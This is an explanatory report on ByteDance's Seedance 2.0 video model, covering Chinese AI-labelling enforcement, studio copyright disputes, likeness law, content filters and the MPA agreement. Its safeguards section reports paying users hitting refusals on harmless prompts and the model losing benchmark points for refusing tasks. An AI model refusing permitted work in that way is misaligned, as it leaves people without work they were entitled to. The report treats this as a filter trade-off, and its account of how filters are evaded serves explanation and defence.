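On 12 February, the day ByteDance officially launched Seedance 2.0, the CAC announced that it had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode (2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls this the first major enforcement action disclosed under the labelling rules. The CAC had enforced the rules on a smaller scale in November 2025, against mobile apps.

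The Spring Festival explains the timing of the action better than the release of Seedance 2.0 does. On the same day, the regulator also announced a monthlong campaign against AI misuse and misinformation around the holiday, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*. The action was hardly a response to Seedance 2.0, which had been available to a limited group for five days and could have produced at most a tiny share of the half a million items.

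The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest, summarises the cases the CAC published. Some accounts had posted unlabelled videos of a dog rescuing a baby at a railway station and another dog taking apart a bomb. Others had invented fires or made violent versions of children's cartoons. Impersonators had copied the faces and voices of athletes, actors, presenters and business people, and some sold New Year greetings in which a celebrity appeared to address the buyer. Shops on Taobao and other sites were selling tutorials and software for removing AI labels, and one social media post advertised a "magic tool" for taking the watermark off Doubao's images.

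On 28 April, the CAC said that the ByteDance apps Jianying, Jimeng and Maoxiang had failed to label AI content effectively. The regulator's response included summonses, orders to correct the problems, warnings and penalties for the people responsible, but Reuters notes that it gave no details. TechNode (2026) lists the Cybersecurity Law and the 2023 measures on generative AI among the rules the apps had broken.

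Jimeng and Jianying both offered Seedance 2.0, so some of the badly labelled videos may well have been made with it. The published account names the apps but not the models behind them, and doesn't specify whether the fault lay in the visible labels, the metadata or the handling of clean copies for subscribers.

On 30 April, the CAC announced another campaign, which also targeted "digital swill," meaning low-quality AI content with muddled logic or harmful values. Inspectors would examine model registration, safety reviews and the security of training datasets, according to gov.cn. Regulators could in principle learn from these inspections which videos ByteDance used to train Seedance, though the CAC has not published any findings about the model.

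Later totals are difficult to compare because the campaigns overlap and count different things:

| Reported in 2026 | What the figures cover | Content removed or penalised | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 February | AI content without labels | More than 543,000 items | 13,421 |
| 2 May | AI content without labels | Not stated | Over 98,000 |
| 12 May | Short videos since January | More than 520,000 videos | Over 68,000 |
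| 1 September | Harmful AI content | More than 5.6 million posts | 49,000 |

The May figure of 98,000 accounts comes from OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). The September figures come from OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), which also gives a figure of 2,400 apps. Yicai Global (2026) gives the short-video totals and reports that in March regulators told 12 major platforms to test and improve their labelling tools.

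The 543,000 items in the February notice equal only about 0.4% of one day's video uploads across the Chinese internet, which Qian puts at more than 130 million.

### What editing does to a label

A label can't stop people from hiding that a video is AI-generated unless it survives ordinary editing. A filmmaker who subscribes to Jimeng might join eight Seedance clips into a two-minute video. The clips may have no visible label if the filmmaker asked for copies without one. Each clip should still have metadata identifying it as AI-generated, but the editing program may not copy that metadata into the file it exports. If the metadata is lost and the filmmaker posts the video without declaring that it is AI-generated, the platform has to recognise it from its appearance and sound alone.

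Nobody in this example tried to remove the label. Qian lists format conversion, re-export and reposting on another platform among the ordinary steps that can remove metadata. Nearly every Seedance film longer than a single clip passes through an editing program. Jianying, one such program, could add new metadata to the films people assemble in it, so its failings in April were more serious than those of an app that only generates clips.

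Visible labels are easily lost too. Someone can trim off a notice that appears only in the opening frame, or crop out or blur one in a corner. If the platform displays the notice beside the player, a copy that a viewer downloads and posts elsewhere has no label unless the file contains its own.

The regulator accepted some of these weaknesses to keep costs down. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC bureau responsible for the technical rules, explained the choices in a 2 February article, available in English in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Invisible watermarks in the picture are more robust than metadata, but smaller platforms would struggle with them, so the measures encourage them without requiring them. The metadata need only record the last platform that distributed a file, which makes a video harder to trace once it has passed through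 several sites. Platforms also have no general duty to detect AI content.

Yu reported that major services had labelled more than 150 billion generated items in about four months. Platforms such as Douyin, Bilibili and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million items, or about 0.15% of that number. Most of the rest were probably chatbot answers and pictures that nobody posted, so the gap does not measure how often platforms failed to label content. Neither total shows what share of the AI videos on a platform has a label. In early June, Qian found that many clearly generated videos on WeChat's video channels and the social network Xiaohongshu (Rednote) still had no label.

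Better detection would help, but it would also introduce errors. Qian cites commercial detectors that identified 91% of fully generated images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly changed. People who make their own work are also affected, and some digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove that they made it. If nearly all of 130 million daily uploads were real footage, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of real videos would mislabel about 1.3 million a day.

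Clips from abroad are another gap. ByteDance's foreign service does not put a visible watermark on Seedance videos by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country.

A label does not solve the problem of consent, even if it stays on the video. Viewers would have known from a notice on Pan's clip that the speech was artificial, but he would still have heard his own voice saying words he had never spoken.

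### State praise and penalties

State media praised Seedance 2.0 in the same week that regulators announced the February penalties. On 10 February, CGTN described the model as a step towards AI systems that act as "digital directors," though it reported Pan's concerns in the same article. Global Times and Beijing Daily celebrated it as a national success. The CAC published its notice on 12 February, and the accounts it punished included some on ByteDance's Douyin.

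Officials would see little contradiction in this. Article 3 of the 2023 measures commits the state to giving development and security equal weight. The February cases concerned false stories, impersonation and harmful cartoons, not the use of AI to make films. The National Radio and Television Administration, one of the four bodies behind the labelling measures, holds an annual contest for AI-made content while punishing people who use AI to alter classic films and dramas.

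Praise did not protect ByteDance from penalties in April, but they were mild for a company of its size. Under the deep synthesis provisions, regulators can require a provider to suspend services that pose significant security risks. ByteDance withdrew the reference feature voluntarily, citing user feedback. It had opened Seedance 2.0 to business customers two weeks before the CAC penalised Jimeng.

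## The copyright dispute and the delayed release abroad

Hollywood's studios asked for much more than China's regulators did. They wanted ByteDance to stop Seedance 2.0 from generating their characters, and some also wanted their films out of its training data. The Motion Picture Association (MPA) complained first, on 12 February 2026, the day of the official launch. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused ByteDance of using American works without permission "on a massive scale" and "in a single day" (Motion Picture Association, 2026). In fact, the first users had been using the model for five days by then, and the Cruise and Pitt clip was already online.

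Disney followed on Friday 13 February with a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand that often precedes a lawsuit. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Disney accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance with "a pirated library" of its characters, and that its lawyer, David Singer, called the copying "willful." American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, compared with a normal maximum of $30,000. At the higher rate, damages for 1,000 works would be $150 million, about what Seedance was reportedly earning Volcano Engine each month by June. A company that continues after such a letter will also find it harder to claim that it didn't know it was infringing.

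| Date in February | Sender | Works and characters named |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Disney | Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu ("Baby Yoda"), Peter Griffin |
| By 16 | Paramount | *South Park*, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Star Trek*, *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* |
| 17 | Warner Bros. | Superman, Batman, *Game of Thrones* |
| 17 | Netflix | *Stranger Things*, *KPop Demon Hunters*, *Squid Game*, *Bridgerton* |
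| By 20 | Sony | Not reported |
| 20 | MPA, for its members | Examples from several studios |

Netflix was the first studio to threaten litigation directly, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*. The company told ByteDance to stop generating the material, remove existing clips, identify every infringement and cut off other companies' access.

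ByteDance responded on Sunday 15 February. According to AFP's report on LexisNexis, the company said it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised use "by users." The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) notes that ByteDance didn't explain what would change. The same day, Li Liang, a vice president of ByteDance's Douyin, announced on Weibo that Seedance would temporarily stop generating realistic human faces and protected characters, according to an AI-generated timeline beside Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026).

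Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the MPA sent the letter on 20 February, the MPA's first to a major AI company, and asked for a written list of specific steps by 27 February. The MPA also said it was still finding infringing clips on social media. Some of those clips may have predated ByteDance's promise, made five days before the letter, so they are weak evidence that the new restrictions had failed.

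### Copying films for training

To train a model on a film, engineers have to copy the film onto their servers. American law reserves copying to the rights holder unless an exception applies, and AI companies rely on the fair use exception. In deciding whether copying is fair use, judges weigh its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

Disney and the MPA allege that ByteDance trained Seedance on studio works without permission. Paramount demanded that the company stop all use of its content in AI systems, according to TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models*. The clips support part of the allegation, because a network that generates Grogu from his name alone must have learned what he looks like. However, it could have learned that from trailers, toy advertisements and fan drawings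 rather than from the series. To prove that ByteDance copied particular films, a studio would probably need the company's internal records, which it could demand in a lawsuit.

ByteDance's best precedents on fair use are from June 2025, when two federal judges in California sided with AI companies over training on books. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but warned that better evidence could often defeat a fair use defence.

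The complaints about Seedance began with what it generates, whereas neither of those cases depended on a chatbot reproducing the authors' books for its users. Netflix relied on this difference when its litigation director wrote that fair use doesn't protect copying works to make a competing product, "especially one that regurgitates the original," according to *Read Netflix's legal letter to ByteDance over a viral AI video tool*.

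Disney's deal with OpenAI helps the studios argue market harm because it shows that at least one AI company was willing to license characters. The deal covered the use of more than 200 characters in Sora, which OpenAI has since closed. But a licence to generate characters is weaker evidence of what anyone would pay to train a model on the studios' work.

ByteDance may have a better defence in where it copied the training videos than in fair use. American copyright law generally doesn't cover copying that takes place entirely abroad, and ByteDance's Seed team has laboratories in China and Singapore as well as the United States. The company has not disclosed where it copied the videos or trained the model.

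Japanese law is more favourable to developers. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act has let them copy works for data analysis without permission, unless this would unreasonably harm the rights holder. The exception doesn't cover copying works to reproduce their creative expression, so Japanese rights holders could argue that it doesn't apply to training a model that can draw their characters on request. China's Copyright Law has no explicit exception for AI training, and the country's 2023 measures on generative AI require developers to respect intellectual property when they train models.

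### Characters in the finished clips

The studios have a stronger case over the clips themselves. American copyright law protects distinctive characters as well as the films they appear in, so a new scene with Spider-Man can infringe even if no frame matches a Marvel film. Copyright doesn't protect stock figures or general ideas, so anyone may film a masked acrobat who swings between towers.

Netflix also objected to clips that copied the "Lady in Silver" gown worn by Sophie Baek in *Bridgerton*, a borderline case because copyright gives clothing limited protection. Its claim would be stronger if a clip also copied the character and the scene in which she wears the gown.

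Parody is often the best defence for an individual clip. If the girl from *The Ring* climbs out of a television to pet a cat, the joke depends on the original film, and the clip is unlikely to replace it. But the defence has to fit each clip, so it wouldn't cover a straight imitation of a fight scene. ByteDance could hardly claim that a paid service that generates Spider-Man for any purpose is a parody.

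Chinese courts have also held an AI service liable for its output. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled that a company had infringed the copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, because its image generator produced pictures of him. The court awarded only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) but required the company to prevent ordinary prompts from producing such pictures. It didn't order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data because the company had used another firm's model. ByteDance trains its own model, so it couldn't avoid such an order on that ground.

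To prove copyright infringement in Japan, a rights holder has to show that the new work is similar to the original and that its maker relied on the original. Government guidance from 2024 treats reliance as likely when the training data included the work. ByteDance might therefore defeat a Japanese claim over training and still lose one over a generated clip.

### Who is responsible for a user's prompt?

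ByteDance's promise to prevent unauthorised use "by users" suggests it will probably argue that users are responsible for any infringement, because they choose the character, type the prompt and post the clip. American courts usually require a deliberate act of copying before holding a company directly liable, and in 1984 the Supreme Court declined to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, because people could also use them lawfully. Seedance also has many lawful uses, including the short dramas that bring in much of its revenue.

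Wayne Smith, a legal executive at Warner Bros., had already rejected this argument. TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, ‘Game of Thrones’* quotes Smith as writing that users "are not the ones at the root cause of the infringement" because Seedance comes "pre-loaded" with the studio's characters. Smith was writing to John Rogovin, ByteDance's general counsel, who had held the same post at Warner Bros. and spent years protecting those characters.

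Smith's distinction is real, because a video recorder contains no films when it leaves the factory. When a user types only the name "Batman," the model supplies the cowl, the cape and the car. ByteDance would have a better defence if the user had uploaded a picture of Batman, because the user would then have provided the protected design. Seedance accepts both kinds of request, and a court might treat them differently.

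Smith also asked why ByteDance had released the model without guardrails if it could add them so quickly. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026) reports Warner's answer that AI companies infringe first for publicity and add protections once lawyers write to them. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had done the same more than once. Sora 2 had caused a very similar dispute only months earlier, which weakens the defense ByteDance could offer that nobody can foresee every misuse of a new model.

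A company can also be liable for helping or encouraging others to infringe. In March 2026, the Supreme Court limited this kind of liability for internet providers whose customers share pirated files. Midjourney, an image generator that Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing, has cited the ruling to try to narrow their case. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios say they can still sue over intentional promotion of infringement. ByteDance could try Midjourney's argument, but Netflix says an official account, @BytePlusGlobal, promoted imitation *Bridgerton* clips with the show's hashtag, which would go beyond providing a tool.

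### Actors' faces and voices

The clip that alarmed Hollywood most, which showed Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting, is a poor example of copyright infringement. Copyright doesn't cover a person's face or voice, and neither man appeared as a studio's character. To prove infringement, a studio would have to show that the fight copied a particular film.

The actors have a different claim, under laws in California, New York, Tennessee and other states that restrict the use of a person's likeness. Some of these laws explicitly cover voices. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, objected to the unauthorised use of their likenesses and voices. These rights belong to the performers, so an agreement with the studios can't settle their claims.

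Free speech is the main defence. California's courts allow a work that adds enough creative expression to a celebrity's likeness, and give satire wide scope. But they have refused this defence to makers of video games that showed real musicians and athletes doing what made them famous. A lifelike video of Tom Cruise in an action scene resembles those games. The location problem also applies here, as does the question of whether the user or ByteDance used the face.

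Chinese law protects recognisable faces and voices more directly, through the Civil Code. In 2012, Japan's Supreme Court recognised celebrities' right to control the commercial appeal of their image, but only against uses mainly meant to exploit that appeal. Using a fake Tom Cruise in an advertisement would probably violate that right, but a director who posts a fake video of him as a joke might not.

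### Conan, Ultraman and Goku

The Japanese government reacted within a day of the official launch. According to Japanese newspaper headlines collected by the OECD, clips made with Seedance showed Ultraman, the boy detective Conan, and Goku from *Dragon Ball*. Some also showed Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, including one in which Ultraman fought her.

Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for economic security, said on 13 February that the government could not overlook the matter and would quickly establish the facts. She also told officials to work to improve the situation. On 26 February, she confirmed that the authorities had asked ByteDance to adjust Seedance, according to Caixin's timeline.

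Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in 2025, lets the government investigate and advise companies but includes no fines, so the government could do little more than make a request. The owners of Conan and Ultraman could still sue under copyright law. The request mattered to ByteDance mainly because the company wanted to sell the model in Japan, where CapCut later offered it.

### How the safeguards work

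A service can intervene before, during or after generation. ByteDance hasn't published its methods, but the usual ones are well known.

A filter first checks the prompt. The simplest filters look for listed names, such as "Darth Vader." Users can avoid these by describing a tall man in black armour with a cape, a breathing mask and a red sword of light, so better filters use a language model to recognise the character from the description. The model must also distinguish Darth Vader from an original villain in black armour.

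The next check covers uploaded files. One program detects human faces, and another converts the picture into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for known characters. This catches a redrawn or recoloured Spider-Man that a search for identical files would miss. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, CapCut blocks images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters. Videos are harder to check because a character may appear for only a few frames.

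A service can also inspect the finished clip and withhold it if a protected character appears. This is the only check that catches a character the user never named or uploaded, but by then the service has already used the computing power to generate the clip. ByteDance hasn't confirmed that it does this.

Finally, CapCut's version adds an invisible watermark to the clip, a pattern of tiny changes to the picture that software can detect. Atlas Cloud (2026) also lists C2PA marks, which are signed records of a file's origin in a common industry format. Ordinary editing can remove these records, like other metadata, more easily than it can remove the watermark. Neither mark prevents users from generating copyrighted characters such as Darth Vader, but both help a studio prove which model produced a clip. The MPA's February examples had depended on posts that named Seedance.

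There is little evidence on how well the filters work, and most of it comes from complaints. In March, The Decoder reported that paying users in China were having trouble with harmless prompts. Seedance 2.5 lost points for refusing tasks in SuperCLUE's October test, which also suggests that the filters were active, but the test didn't measure how many protected characters got past them.

The same filter can give both studios and users good reason to complain. Suppose that users request a protected character in 20 of every 1,000 prompts, and that the filter catches 95% of these but wrongly blocks 3% of the rest. It then blocks 19 infringing prompts and about 29 harmless ones, so roughly 60% of the blocked prompts are harmless. One infringing prompt still gets through for every 1,000 prompts submitted. At a million prompts a day, that would mean 1,000 new infringing clips daily.

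The invented figures illustrate a real conflict. A stricter filter would reduce complaints from studios but increase complaints from users. To measure both kinds of error, a tester would need prompts for protected characters, with and without their names, and prompts for original characters of similar types.

*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes that it was unclear whether CapCut's protections also applied to clips made through other companies' services. If they don't, a user whom CapCut refuses can make the clip through a reseller. Netflix aimed to close this gap when it demanded that ByteDance revoke third-party access.

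### The pause and the release by region

ByteDance had meant to sell Seedance 2.0 abroad much sooner. The Decoder gives 24 February as the official date for opening the API, which lets companies use the model in their own software. ByteDance missed that date amid rumours of copyright trouble. It then planned to launch in mid-March, through BytePlus for companies and a separate app for consumers.

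On Saturday 14 March, The Information reported that ByteDance had paused the global launch, according to Reuters' *ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes* (2026). Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, but Caixin confirmed it two days later with people close to the company. ByteDance's lawyers were working on the legal problems while engineers added protections. The company was also short of computing capacity that winter, which may have made a delay easier to accept.

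Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, then wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, calling for the company to shut the model down. Blackburn's office released the letter on 17 March with *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026). The senators called the promised safeguards "a delay tactic" and told the company to remove unlicensed works from its data, though that would not undo the existing model's training on them.

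Some of the senators' evidence was unreliable. They wrote that the Cruise and Pitt clip appeared in the 24 hours after the launch on 12 February, but it had appeared a day or two before the launch. They also wrote that ByteDance had introduced Seedance into American markets, when it had just postponed the model's launch outside China. They repeated a creator's claim to have copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents. At Volcano Engine's March price, nine cents buys about two-thirds of a second of 720p video, without counting failed attempts. App credits may have been cheaper, but the claim is not a reliable estimate of what an imitation costs.

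A letter from two senators has no legal force, and ByteDance didn't shut Seedance down. CapCut was bringing the model to consumers in new markets by 25 March, 11 days after the first report of the delay, but companies abroad had to wait until 14 April, when BytePlus opened its service.

| Market | Access to Seedance 2.0 in 2026 |
|---|---|
| China | Limited test from 7 February, official launch on 12 February |
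| First foreign markets | Through CapCut in the second half of March |
| Companies outside China | Through BytePlus from 14 April |
| The United States, Japan, some European countries, the Middle East, Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia | Available to paying CapCut users by the spring |

Atlas Cloud says Dreamina opened around 24 February, which seems inconsistent with the launch being on hold in March. The site may have opened without full access to the new model.

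American users got the model in CapCut later than users in the first foreign markets. By then it blocked real faces and protected characters and added a hidden watermark. The studios had gained restrictions on what users could upload and generate, but no public account of the training data. The model was still Seedance 2.0, and there was no sign that ByteDance had retrained it without the studios' films.

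### The August agreement

The MPA and ByteDance began talks soon after the February letter and announced a memorandum of understanding on 17 August. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) describes it as a shared framework for protecting films and television in Seedance and in ByteDance's image model, Seedream. The framework covers services including TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina. Rivkin, who in February had accused ByteDance of disregarding the law, praised its "constructive engagement." Rogovin made a similar statement for ByteDance about continued cooperation.

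Both sides said the newer models, including Seedance 2.5, have better protections. They didn't publish the terms of their agreement, so outsiders can't check whether ByteDance has kept them. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out that the agreement deals much more with what the models generate than with how ByteDance trained them. The agreement isn't a licence, and neither side announced any payment to the studios.

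The agreement is consistent with how companies responded to Disney's earlier cease-and-desist letters. Character.AI, a chatbot company, changed how it used Disney's characters after receiving one in September 2025, and Google reportedly removed dozens of AI videos after receiving another that December. The studios did sue MiniMax, so a Chinese headquarters doesn't rule out a lawsuit. But ByteDance had more to offer in negotiations, because it controls apps where many of the clips are made and shared. It also risked more in a lawsuit, because a court could reach its large United States business more easily than offices in Beijing.

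No studio lawsuit over Seedance was widely known by the time of the August agreement. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to the model and has an interest in reassuring customers, reported none five months after the launch. The Next Web presented the agreement as an alternative to going to court.

In an American lawsuit, Ted Entertainment, which runs YouTube channels, alleges that ByteDance wrongly scraped YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo, an earlier video generator. In early October, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that ByteDance must answer the suit, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). The ruling doesn't concern Seedance or decide whether ByteDance broke the law. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the plaintiffs could learn how ByteDance collected its training videos.

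Unless the studios gave up their right to sue in the unpublished terms, they can wait for the result before bringing claims. American law gives rights holders three years to sue for copyright infringement, so the studios would have until February 2029 to sue over the first Seedance clips.
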